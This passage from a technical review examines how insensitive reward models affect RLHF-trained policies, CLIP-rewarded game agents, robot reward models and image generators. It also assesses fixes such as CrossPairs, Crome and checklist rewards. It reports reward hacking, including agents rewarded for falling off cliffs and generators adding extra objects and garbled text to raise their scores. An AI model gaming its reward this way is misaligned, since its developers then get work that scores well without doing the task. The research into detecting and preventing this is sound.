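HPSv3++ tried to improve this with better labels. Its dataset has six generated images for each of about 185,000 prompts, and annotators judged aesthetics and fidelity to the text separately. The fidelity instructions mention actions, spatial relations and left–right orientation. After filtering, about 95,000 comparisons for fidelity and 117,000 for aesthetics remained. The table shows accuracy on held-out fidelity comparisons.

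| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 with a newer backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.4% |
| The same, after training on both kinds of label | 79.8% |
| HPSv3++, after a second stage of training | 88.1% |

The newer backbone alone did not improve accuracy, while the new labels raised it by 12 points. This fits the view that preference data limit a reward model's use of the prompt more than its architecture does.

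The last gain is harder to interpret. The second stage added unlabelled images from several generators, and its only human labels were about aesthetics, yet accuracy on fidelity rose by another 8 points. One explanation is that images that follow the prompt also tend to look better, so a reward model can predict many fidelity labels from appearance. On MJ-Bench's alignment pairs, HPSv3++ scored 69.8%, less than one point above HPSv3. Swapped captions would more directly test whether the model can judge how well an image matches its prompt, but *HPSv3++* reports no results on them.

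## What happens to a policy trained against an insensitive reward

Training a policy against a reward model that ignores who did what to whom leaves the policy's rate of role errors about the same, because getting the roles wrong does not change the reward. These errors become more common only if the wrong version of a response earns more reward for some other feature.

### When errors persist and when they grow

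RLHF maximises the average of R(x, y), which is the reward r(x, y) minus the drift penalty β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. At the maximum, R has the same value for every response to a prompt. Otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from a response with a low R to one with a high R. Let y⁺ be a correct summary and y⁻ the same summary with the roles reversed. Setting their values of R equal gives

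π(y⁻ | x) / π(y⁺ | x) = [π₀(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] × exp([r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)] / β).

Suppose the starting model writes the correct version 90% of the time and the reversed version 10% of the time, and β is 0.25. If both versions get the same score, the exponential is 1 and the error rate stays at 10%. If the reversed version scores 0.5 higher, its odds rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 and the error rate becomes 45%. If it scores 0.5 lower, the error rate falls to 1.5%.

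The formula compares two responses that differ only in the roles they assign. A reward model might fail a ranking test by scoring a long false summary above a short true one, yet still reduce the policy's errors, because the policy can also write a long true summary, which may score higher still. Weak sensitivity to roles may therefore do less damage in training than ranking tests suggest.

Sometimes a policy can't both be accurate and earn the highest reward. Suppose a news story reports that a man bit a dog, and the reward model scores sentences higher when they describe ordinary events. Every correct summary must mention the odd event, so "The dog bit the man" earns more. Training would then make the error more common.

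The formula describes an ideal end point. Real training stops earlier and changes weights that all prompts share. If the reward ignores roles, those changes could weaken the policy's ability to track roles as a side effect, and only the drift penalty would limit the damage.

### A best-of-n example

Best-of-n selection shows the same pattern without any training. Suppose a policy reverses the roles in 10% of its summaries, and a third of its summaries are long. The reward model scores long summaries 1 and short ones 0, and developers break ties at random. The table shows how often the selected summary reverses the roles.

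| Summaries generated | Errors equally common in long and short summaries | Errors in 20% of long and 5% of short summaries | Same errors, with a small penalty for reversed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 17% | 9% |
| 16 | 10% | 20% | 0.5% |

Generating more summaries doesn't change the error rate if length is unrelated to errors. But when long summaries are wrong more often, selecting from 16 summaries doubles the error rate, because at least one of them is almost always long and a fifth of the long ones are wrong.

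The penalty in the last column is smaller than the reward for length, so a long false summary still scores higher than a short true one. The penalty nearly eliminates the errors even so, because 16 attempts almost always include a long true summary, which outscores the long false ones. Real scores vary for many reasons and seldom tie, so a small penalty would determine the choice less often than it does here.

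### Game-playing agents rewarded by CLIP

Some researchers have trained agents to follow instructions by rewarding them with the cosine similarity between embeddings of their behaviour and of the instruction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, investigated why such agents often learned poorly. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft; *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game; and a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch objects in a set order.

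These games give an agent little reward until it has completed a long series of steps, so the researchers supplied a written walkthrough, with 97 instructions for *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent earned similarity rewards for the current instruction until their total reached a cap, then moved on to the next.

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP and X-CLIP, a similar model for video, on examples of expert play matched with instructions. They had about 80,000 examples for Crafter and Minigrid but only about 300 for *Montezuma's Revenge*. They altered correct pairs of video and instruction so that the video no longer fulfilled the instruction. They played the video backwards, negated the instruction ("do not do" the task), or joined two tasks and swapped their order in either the video or the text. They also cut one of two joined tasks from the video, so that the agent did only half of what the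 instruction asked.

The altered pairs still got high similarity scores in all three games, even though the fine-tuning had included similar altered pairs as hard negatives.

X-CLIP was no better than CLIP, so the researchers used only CLIP to train agents. The Pixl2R version of the reward was computed from only the latest frame, and the ELLM- version from several recent frames. For comparison, they also used DEIR, an exploration reward that encourages agents to reach unfamiliar situations and doesn't use the instructions. The table shows the agents' scores, which combine their success rates on the separate steps of each game.

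| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, recent frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| CLIP, latest frame, plus exploration | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| CLIP, recent frames, plus exploration | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In every game, agents with only a CLIP reward did worse than agents with only the exploration reward. The CLIP-only agents also did worse than agents with no added reward, although the difference in *Montezuma's Revenge* was tiny for the version that used recent frames. In that game, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

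These results don't establish how much of the harm came from insensitivity to order or negation. CLIP also handled Minigrid's abstract shapes poorly, and more than a quarter of the pairs it accepted in a validation test were wrong. In Crafter, the walkthrough itself was part of the problem, because it had no instructions for emergencies such as a zombie attack.

Another experiment provides cleaner evidence about order. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with a program with access to the agent's exact position, which removed CLIP's other mistakes. The agents had to leave the first part of the game through a locked door, and all received an exploration reward, this time RND.

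| Reward for following instructions | Reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Correct | 100% |
| Small extra rewards for coming near each target | 73.3% |
| Rewards for later steps even if earlier ones are unfinished | 16.7% |

Agents whose reward ignored order kept trying to follow the last instruction, to walk left to the door, without first fetching the key. Completing every step would still have earned them the maximum total reward, but walking toward the door brought an immediate reward, which made the wrong order more attractive during learning. The experiment concerns the order of tasks, not the roles within a sentence.

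### Why rewarding failures may do more harm

If a reward model can't distinguish success from a similar failure, it must reward both or neither. Huang and colleagues argued that rewarding a failure (a *false positive*) does more harm than missing a success (a *false negative*). An agent that misses a deserved reward can still reach the goal by exploring, but an agent rewarded for a failure repeats it more often as it learns.

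Their mathematical argument treats the added reward as an estimate, h(s), of how much reward the agent can still earn from a situation s. Earlier work on such estimates gives an upper limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. The limit contains two sums:

- one adds up how far h falls below the true value along the best policy's path;
- the other adds up how far h exceeds the value that the agent could obtain with the added reward, along the agent's own path.

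If h is suitably conservative everywhere, the second sum can't be positive, so one can ignore it. A single overestimate can break this guarantee. Because the agent seeks out situations with high estimates, one overestimate can lead it to others, and the sum may keep growing.

This makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it. Underestimates increase the first sum, so false negatives matter too. A higher upper limit on the agent's shortfall also doesn't mean the shortfall itself is larger.

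The researchers also compared the two errors experimentally, either removing a percentage of the deserved rewards or adding a small one-off reward at the same percentage of locations on the map. The undeserved rewards lowered the agents' final scores more. But only a few locations deserve a reward, so the same percentage probably produced many more undeserved rewards than missing ones.

The difference may matter less for language models. In RLHF, the best policy depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so no fixed score marks a response as rewarded. But an agent that collects CLIP's similarity score at every step receives a high reward even when it does nothing useful, if CLIP scores everything highly.

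### Rewarding less often

Huang and colleagues designed a reward called BIMI to limit what agents could earn from false positives. For an instruction l and behaviour τ, it pays

max(1[s(τ, l) ≥ q] − p(l), 0).

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the similarity s reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The researchers set q so that about 90% of correct pairs in a separate sample would pass. p(l) is the share of time steps at which the previous version of the policy passed the threshold for that instruction. If that share was 30%, the reward for passing is 0.7. The agent receives this reward once, and the walkthrough moves on.

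With the latest-frame version, BIMI raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 and the *Montezuma's Revenge* score from 0.142 to 0.162, but lowered the Crafter score from 9.4 to 8.0. Crafter agents must repeat actions such as drinking water, and p(l) reduces the reward for actions that occur often.

Adding instructions to the exploration reward through BIMI clearly helped in only one of the three games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the combination scored 0.267, compared with 0.174 for exploration alone. In Minigrid it scored only slightly higher than exploration alone (57.7 versus 55.5), and in Crafter it scored much lower (11.0 versus 19.7).

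BIMI stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but it does not make CLIP more sensitive to structure. A video of the wrong action still earns the reward if its similarity passes the threshold.

None of these rewards came from human preferences. The experiments show how much damage an insensitive reward can do to an agent, but they don't show that preference-trained reward models cause the same damage.

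### Robots that fail while the reward rises

Newer reward models for robots also reward failures. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three of them with human judgments of real robot videos. ReWind was trained on successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict a robot's progress on a task. GVL prompts a general model, here GPT-5, to assess the video without further training.

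On pick-and-place tasks, the reward models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72–77% of the time. On tool-use tasks, this fell to 52–62%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the rewards from all three models rose throughout. In another, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the rewards from GVL and ReWind kept rising. Ignoring the "without" clause would explain the error with the lid, but the instruction for the nuts had no such clause. Most of the problem seems to be that the models reward visible progress and overlook how well the robot does the task.

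Tian and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of failures in the training data. To test this, they added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding failure videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step rewards for the failed attempts improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The descriptions came from people's comments on the same tasks, so the gains may be smaller for unfamiliar kinds of failure.

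The researchers did not train a robot with any of these rewards, but to produce their rankings they added up each model's rewards over the whole video. If training used the same total, a careless robot that made progress quickly could earn more than a careful, slower one, and training would then make carelessness more common.

### Repairs to a text reward model

For text, Shen and colleagues trained policies with two different reward models. They also proposed two fixes, which need little extra compute, for the near-chance scores of standard reward models on Contrast Instructions.

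*ConvexDA* changes the training data by replacing words in the responses with synonyms. For each preference pair, it makes five versions of the responses, converts them into vectors, reduces the vectors to two dimensions, and picks a version at a corner of the region they span. That version replaces the original, so the amount of training data stays the same.

*RewardFusion* adjusts the reward model's score for a response by averaging it with the rewards of similar training examples. It uses only examples whose similarity to the prompt and response is above 0.95, and it gives more weight to closer matches.

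| Method | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| RewardFusion | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| ConvexDA | 56.5% | 53.7% |
| Both | 57.3% | 54.1% |

Neither repair trains a reward model to distinguish roles. Replacing words with synonyms is meant to preserve meaning, so it adds no examples in which a rearrangement makes a response worse. RewardFusion could even weaken sensitivity to roles. Suppose a correct summary scores 3 and its reversal scores 1, both are in the training data, and their similarity is 0.97 because they share all their words. The weighted average gives the correct summary (3 + 0.97 × 1) / 1.97 = 2.02 and the reversal (1 + 0.97 × 3) / 1.97 = 1.98. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.03.

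Shen and colleagues then trained two policies from LLaMA-7B to answer questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. One policy was trained with the standard reward model and the other with a more consistent one. According to the main text, the more consistent reward model had trained on extra examples in the Contrast Instructions format. But an appendix describes it as the one with ConvexDA, so it is unclear which change the experiment tested.

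People rated answers to 500 questions, and GPT-4 graded the policies from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations.

| Measure | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |

The gain in usefulness was statistically significant, and the raters also preferred the second policy's answers overall. This is evidence that a better reward model can produce a better policy. There is little reason to think the gain came from greater sensitivity to sentence structure, because a reward model can improve on Contrast Instructions just by matching content more closely. No one counted how often either policy confused roles or misapplied a negation.

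Length may also explain part of the difference. In most of the paper's sample answers, the policy trained with the standard reward model gave longer answers, and the researchers noticed that these tended to become less useful as they went on. A reward model that favoured long answers less would produce a similar improvement. Comparing a single pair of policies also can't separate the effect of the reward from chance differences between training runs.

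### Is word overlap enough?

A reward much cruder than a trained reward model can produce a good policy. Chang, Kim and colleagues (*BLEUBERI*, 2025) trained language models with BLEU as the reward. BLEU is a machine translation measure that counts how many words and short phrases a response shares with a reference answer. On 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, BLEU with five reference answers agreed with people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response.

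BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words, so it is not a pure bag-of-words measure. It combines the share of sequences that match at each length and lowers the score of responses shorter than the reference. The table shows BLEU scores against the reference "The nurse accused the doctor". The calculation adds one to each match count and each total to avoid zeros.

| Response | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
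|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse accused the doctor | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| The doctor accused the nurse | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.51 |
| The doctor was accused by the nurse | 5 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0.32 |

BLEU penalises the role reversal, but it penalises the passive sentence more, even though the passive sentence is true. It detects changes from the reference's wording but cannot determine whether they alter the meaning.

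Chang and colleagues trained three models on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained models' answers had the lowest BLEU scores. For each prompt, the model generated eight responses, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The table gives each model's average score on four instruction-following benchmarks, with a language model as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
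|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama had already learned to imitate reference answers) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the reference answers for as many steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked almost as well as training with the reward model on two of the three language models, and slightly better on the third. Random rewards gave poor results, so not just any reward would have worked. But BLEU has an advantage over a reward model because it compares each response with a good answer to the same prompt. Training on those answers by imitation worked at least as well as BLEU, except on Llama, where it did negligibly worse, so much of BLEU's success probably comes from those answers.

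Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. The researchers also used VeriScore, a program that extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. The BLEU-trained model scored higher than the one trained with the reward model on two of three question sets and about the same on the third.

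These evaluations could detect a serious loss of quality and found none, but they could easily miss a change in role errors. If a policy reversed roles in 1% of its answers, a sample of 120 would contain about one such answer. VeriScore could catch a reversed historical fact, such as Caesar killing Brutus, but it combines all the claims in an answer into one score and does not check whether a summary agrees with the text in the prompt.

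The results are consistent with an insensitive reward leaving role errors roughly as common as before. A language model that seldom confuses roles can learn better formatting and fuller answers from BLEU without needing to be corrected on roles. The risk is greater when the starting policy often makes the error, as image generators still do with swapped attributes, or when the error earns extra reward. Measuring the effect directly would require giving a policy reversible prompts, such as the nurse's complaint and the same complaint with the roles swapped, and counting role reversals before and after training.

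## Training pairs that differ only in structure

If reward models ignore structure because preference data rarely require attention to it, adding pairs that do should help. Su and colleagues tested this on image reward models with what they call *CrossPairs*.

### How CrossPairs are made

A CrossPair consists of one image, a correct caption and an altered, false one. Both captions share the image, so its appeal cancels out of the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The CrossPairs were converted from five existing datasets and required no new images or human labels. The training mix also includes ordinary preference pairs from ImageRewardDB.

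| Source | Images | What makes the false caption false | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Rendered shapes | Objects exchange attributes | 8,750 | 5.6% |
| ColorSwap | AI-generated pictures | Objects exchange colours | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| SpatialSense | Photographs | "Left" becomes "right", "above" becomes "under" | 9,712 | 6.2% |
| VSR | Photographs | The same | 6,664 | 4.2% |
| TallyQA | Photographs | The count is off by one | 10,318 | 6.6% |
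| ImageRewardDB | AI-generated pictures | (Ordinary pairs: two images, one prompt) | 119,765 | 76.2% |

Of the 157,209 pairs, only those from CLEVR and ColorSwap, about 7% of the total, rearrange a caption without replacing any of its words. The spatial edits replace a word, but judging them still requires structure. "The cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" contain the same words, so a bag-of-words scorer cannot reliably tell whether "left" is correct for a given photograph. Judging the counting edits does not require structure in this way. No edit reverses who acts on whom, and none adds or moves a negation.

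Some of the false captions, such as "The table is above the plate", may be recognisable as false without the image. ColorSwap avoids this shortcut because each of its captions is true of one picture and false of another.

### What the added pairs changed

Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-2B on this mixture with the same layers, reward head and settings they had used for preferences alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

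| Test | Before training | Preferences only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB (preferences) | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| SugarCrepe, additions | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | 94.2 | 88.1 | 92.8 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| What'sUp (positions) | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CV-Bench, relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
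| CV-Bench, counting | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
| Average of the eight caption tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |

CrossPairs returned the average caption-test score to its level before training, and they did not reduce accuracy on preferences. The model and training method stayed the same, so the preference data must have caused much of the original drop.

However, the average overstates the recovery because the model became better at counting than it had ever been. Without the two counting tests, the average fell from 90.0% to 80.9% with preference training, then rose to 86.8%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. Accuracy on Winoground recovered only about half of its loss. Accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial relations fell by another four points, although two of the sources cover spatial relations.

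That last result may be specific to one model. In the same experiment with SmolVLM2, CrossPairs raised accuracy on the same relations from 55.5% to 62.9%. Overall, though, the recovery was less complete, as CrossPairs restored only five of the 12 points that SmolVLM2 had lost on swaps.

To test whether the paired format matters, the researchers also turned the same five sources into ordinary questions with answers such as a count or "True". They trained Qwen3-2B to predict the answers while it learned preferences through the reward head. It averaged 82.2% on the caption tests, so more than half of the gain came from the material rather than the pairing. But its accuracy on Winoground was 66.6%, no better than with preferences alone. One explanation is that CrossPairs train both the backbone and the new head, which has to put scores for different captions on a common scale, while answering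 questions only helps the backbone retain what it has learned.

### Did the model learn more than the edits?

The caption tests use different datasets from the training pairs, but most have the same format and similar edits. Accuracy rose most on positions, counts and swapped attributes, which the training edits also change. The gains on SugarCrepe's additions (3.8 points) and Winoground (4.8 points) are better evidence of general improvement, because no training edit adds anything to a caption and Winoground's rearrangements are much more varied than the training edits.

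MJ-Bench, in which the reward model chooses between two generated images for one prompt, provides a more independent test.

| MJ-Bench alignment | Preferences only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Counting | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| Positions | 67.1% | 75.0% |
| Actions | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Objects | 61.0% | 65.7% |
| Attributes | 62.0% | 66.4% |

A term that depends only on the prompt can't affect these results, so the reward model must have become better at judging which image fits, in addition to any improvement in comparing captions.

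The seven-point gain on actions is encouraging because no training edit involved an action. But an image can fail such a prompt by leaving the action out, so the gain doesn't show that the model would detect the error if the prompt described a dog chasing a man and the image showed a man chasing a dog. Attributes improved least, although swapped attributes are the only edits in the mixture that purely rearrange a caption.

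Su and colleagues did not test edits that leave a caption true. Every altered caption in CrossPairs is false, as were the altered captions in the hard-negative training that made some versions of CLIP penalise true rewordings. A simple test would be to check whether "the plate is right of the cup" scores as well as "the cup is left of the plate".

### Selecting images and training generators

The researchers then used the reward model to choose among images generated from GenEval prompts, which specify objects, colours, positions and counts. When it chose the best of 50 SD-Turbo images for each prompt, 64.5% of the chosen images were correct, compared with 62.4% for the next-best reward model, HPSv3. With FLUX.1-schnell, the figure was 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for plain CLIP.

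CLIP came second, which suggests that a bag-of-features scorer can catch many of the mistakes in these images, such as a missing object. The model trained on preferences alone did only marginally worse than the one also trained on CrossPairs, and for some combinations of generator and number of images it did no worse. CrossPairs may therefore account for only part of the lead over HPSv3.

The difference was much larger when the reward models were used to train a generator. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning on prompts that users had written for another project, then measured its accuracy on GenEval. Accuracy fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to about 39% after 50 with the preference-only reward, but rose to 61.5% when the reward model's training data included CrossPairs. A second generator, SANA, reached about 56% with CrossPairs and did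 not improve without them.

This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary preference-trained reward can make a policy worse at composition, because the two rewards differ only in the added pairs. It also fits the distinction between errors that persist and errors that grow. Best-of-n selection can only choose among images the generator already makes, but training moves the generator toward whatever scores well, including attractive images that ignore part of the prompt.

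The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers deliberately used sampling settings that make the untrained generator produce poor images, which left more room for improvement, and they don't estimate how much results vary between training runs. The GenEval score also combines several skills. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench, the generator trained with CrossPairs had its clearest advantage on positions and numbers. On colours, the category closest to an attribute swap, it was about level with generators trained on the best other rewards.

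Using CrossPairs did not make the images noticeably less attractive. Stable Diffusion's images had an automatic aesthetic score of 6.42 both with and without CrossPairs, while SANA's scored 6.41 with them and 6.50 without.

### Text responses edited one quality at a time

The closest equivalent for text would keep the response and change the prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tried something similar, comparing responses to different prompts and using a stronger reward model to label the pairs. Training on these pairs produced better reward models than training on the usual same-prompt pairs, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. The cross-prompt pairs constrain how scores compare across prompts, but the responses differ too, so a good response can still score higher without matching its prompt.

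In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) kept the prompt and edited the response. Their method, Crome, starts from about 60,000 preference pairs. For each question, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that a good answer needs. Given a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Gemini then changes one quality at a time, making the preferred response worse and the rejected response better. The reward model learns to score each original above its degraded version and each upgraded version above its original.

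Crome also includes pairs that should tie. It attaches two responses to an unrelated question, so that neither answers it, and trains the reward model to score them equally. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss on such a pair is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two responses score the same (Δ = 0), and rises to 1.13 when Δ is 2. Almost every prompt is unrelated to any given response, so a response's average score over all prompts is close to its score under an unrelated one. Training on ties therefore directly reduces differences in the response-only term, so length or polish is less likely to decide a comparison.

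The table compares three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses to other questions. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench because it had not been released.

| Reward model | Held-out preferences | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

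Crome was slightly worse on held-out pairs from the original dataset but clearly better on both benchmarks, so testing only on ordinary preferences would again have missed the improvement. Most of its lead over RRM on RewardBench came from safety questions (84% against 73%). It did worse than RRM on hard chat questions (66% against 69%).

The ties contributed to these gains. In a version of Crome that compares two responses at once, adding any kind of tie the researchers tried, including ties between a response and its paraphrase, gave better results than training on the upgraded and degraded responses alone. The full method also raised accuracy on unedited benchmark inputs, unlike the penalty that Wu and colleagues used to tie paraphrases together. Training on edits that should change the score may have kept the ties from evening out scores that should differ.

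None of Crome's edits targets roles or negation. When the language model makes a response less accurate, it might swap two people or insert a "not", but it can make any other mistake instead. In the global-warming example, it wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". The benchmarks contain no role reversals, so the results don't show whether Crome helps with them. Training on the ties can't teach roles, because the ties require both accusations to get the same score under an unrelated question, and a scorer that ignores roles already does that.

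The method could cover roles if one of the qualities it degraded were "names the right people in the right roles". The rewrites would need careful checking, since language models seldom change only one thing. In the same example, the rewrite meant to make the answer wordier also added the false claim that sunlight reflected from cleared land causes warming, and the automatic check passed it.

### Scoring faithfulness separately

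Developers can also leave the preference model unchanged and add a separate reward for following the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to two leading image generators. Its preference model learned from about five million votes on Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of AI models.

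The faithfulness reward scores each generated image against a checklist, following a method from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026). A language model turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, covering objects, colours, counts, positions, actions and style. A vision-language model then answers them for each image, and the reward is the share answered "yes". Some questions depend on the answers to others. For example, if the image contains no dog, the vision-language model is not given the question about what the dog is doing, and that question counts as failed.

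A checklist can detect swapped attributes because each question names an object together with its property. For "red cube, blue ball", an image with the colours swapped fails both "Is the cube red?" and "Is the ball blue?" The model that answers the questions still has to match each property to the right object. The method may still help, since the vision-language models that Su and colleagues tested before preference training were mostly much better at this than the reward models.

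Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with different combinations of rewards. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the trained generator's images to the original's, counting ties as half.

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus a penalty for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |

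Neither reward was enough by itself. With the preference reward alone, the generator's faithfulness to prompts fell below the original's and kept falling as training continued, even though the reward model was trained on five million votes. More preference data of the usual kind evidently does not solve the problem.

With the faithfulness reward alone, images lost detail, scenery and sometimes the requested style. The combined reward did better but encouraged extra objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

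The researchers therefore added a second checklist, which penalises things that the prompt did not request. When applied to every prompt, it flattened backgrounds that users would have welcomed, so they restricted it to prompts that call for strict adherence. The generator had also begun to add garbled text and make cartoons look like photographs, so they cancelled any positive preference reward for an image with either fault. Because avoiding the faults earned no extra reward, the generator had no new score to exploit. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly adds a separate reward to discourage visual artefacts that existing reward models miss.

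Ban and colleagues averaged the weights of two such generators, and Arena users rated the result 69 points above the original FLUX.2-dev, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. These human votes support the judge models' assessment. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and no one checked the faithfulness questions by hand.

### Costs and failure modes

CrossPairs add about a third to the number of training pairs and require no new labels. Crome takes more work to prepare because it uses ten rewrites per preference pair, or about 600,000 before checking and filtering. Neither method makes the reward model slower at scoring responses.

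A checklist takes more compute each time a developer uses it. Ban and colleagues generated 1,152 images per training step. At 18 questions per image, a judge with 27 billion parameters answers as many as 21,000 questions per step, or three million over 150 steps.

A checklist, however, covers whatever the prompt mentions, while added pairs are reliable only for the kinds of edit they contain. With CrossPairs, a single score also still combines how well the image matches the prompt with how appealing it is, so developers can't adjust the balance between the two. Separate rewards let developers set the weights, but a policy can exploit each reward, and Ban and colleagues had to add several rules to prevent this.

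Because the checklist weights all questions equally, it also penalizes role reversals only lightly. If a prompt asks for a dog chasing a man and the generator draws the man chasing the dog, the image still passes "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a man?" and fails only the question about who is chasing whom. On a list of 18 questions, that failure lowers the faithfulness reward by less than 6%. Leaving out the dog lowers it by at least twice as much, because the image then fails both "Is there a dog?" and the question about the chase.
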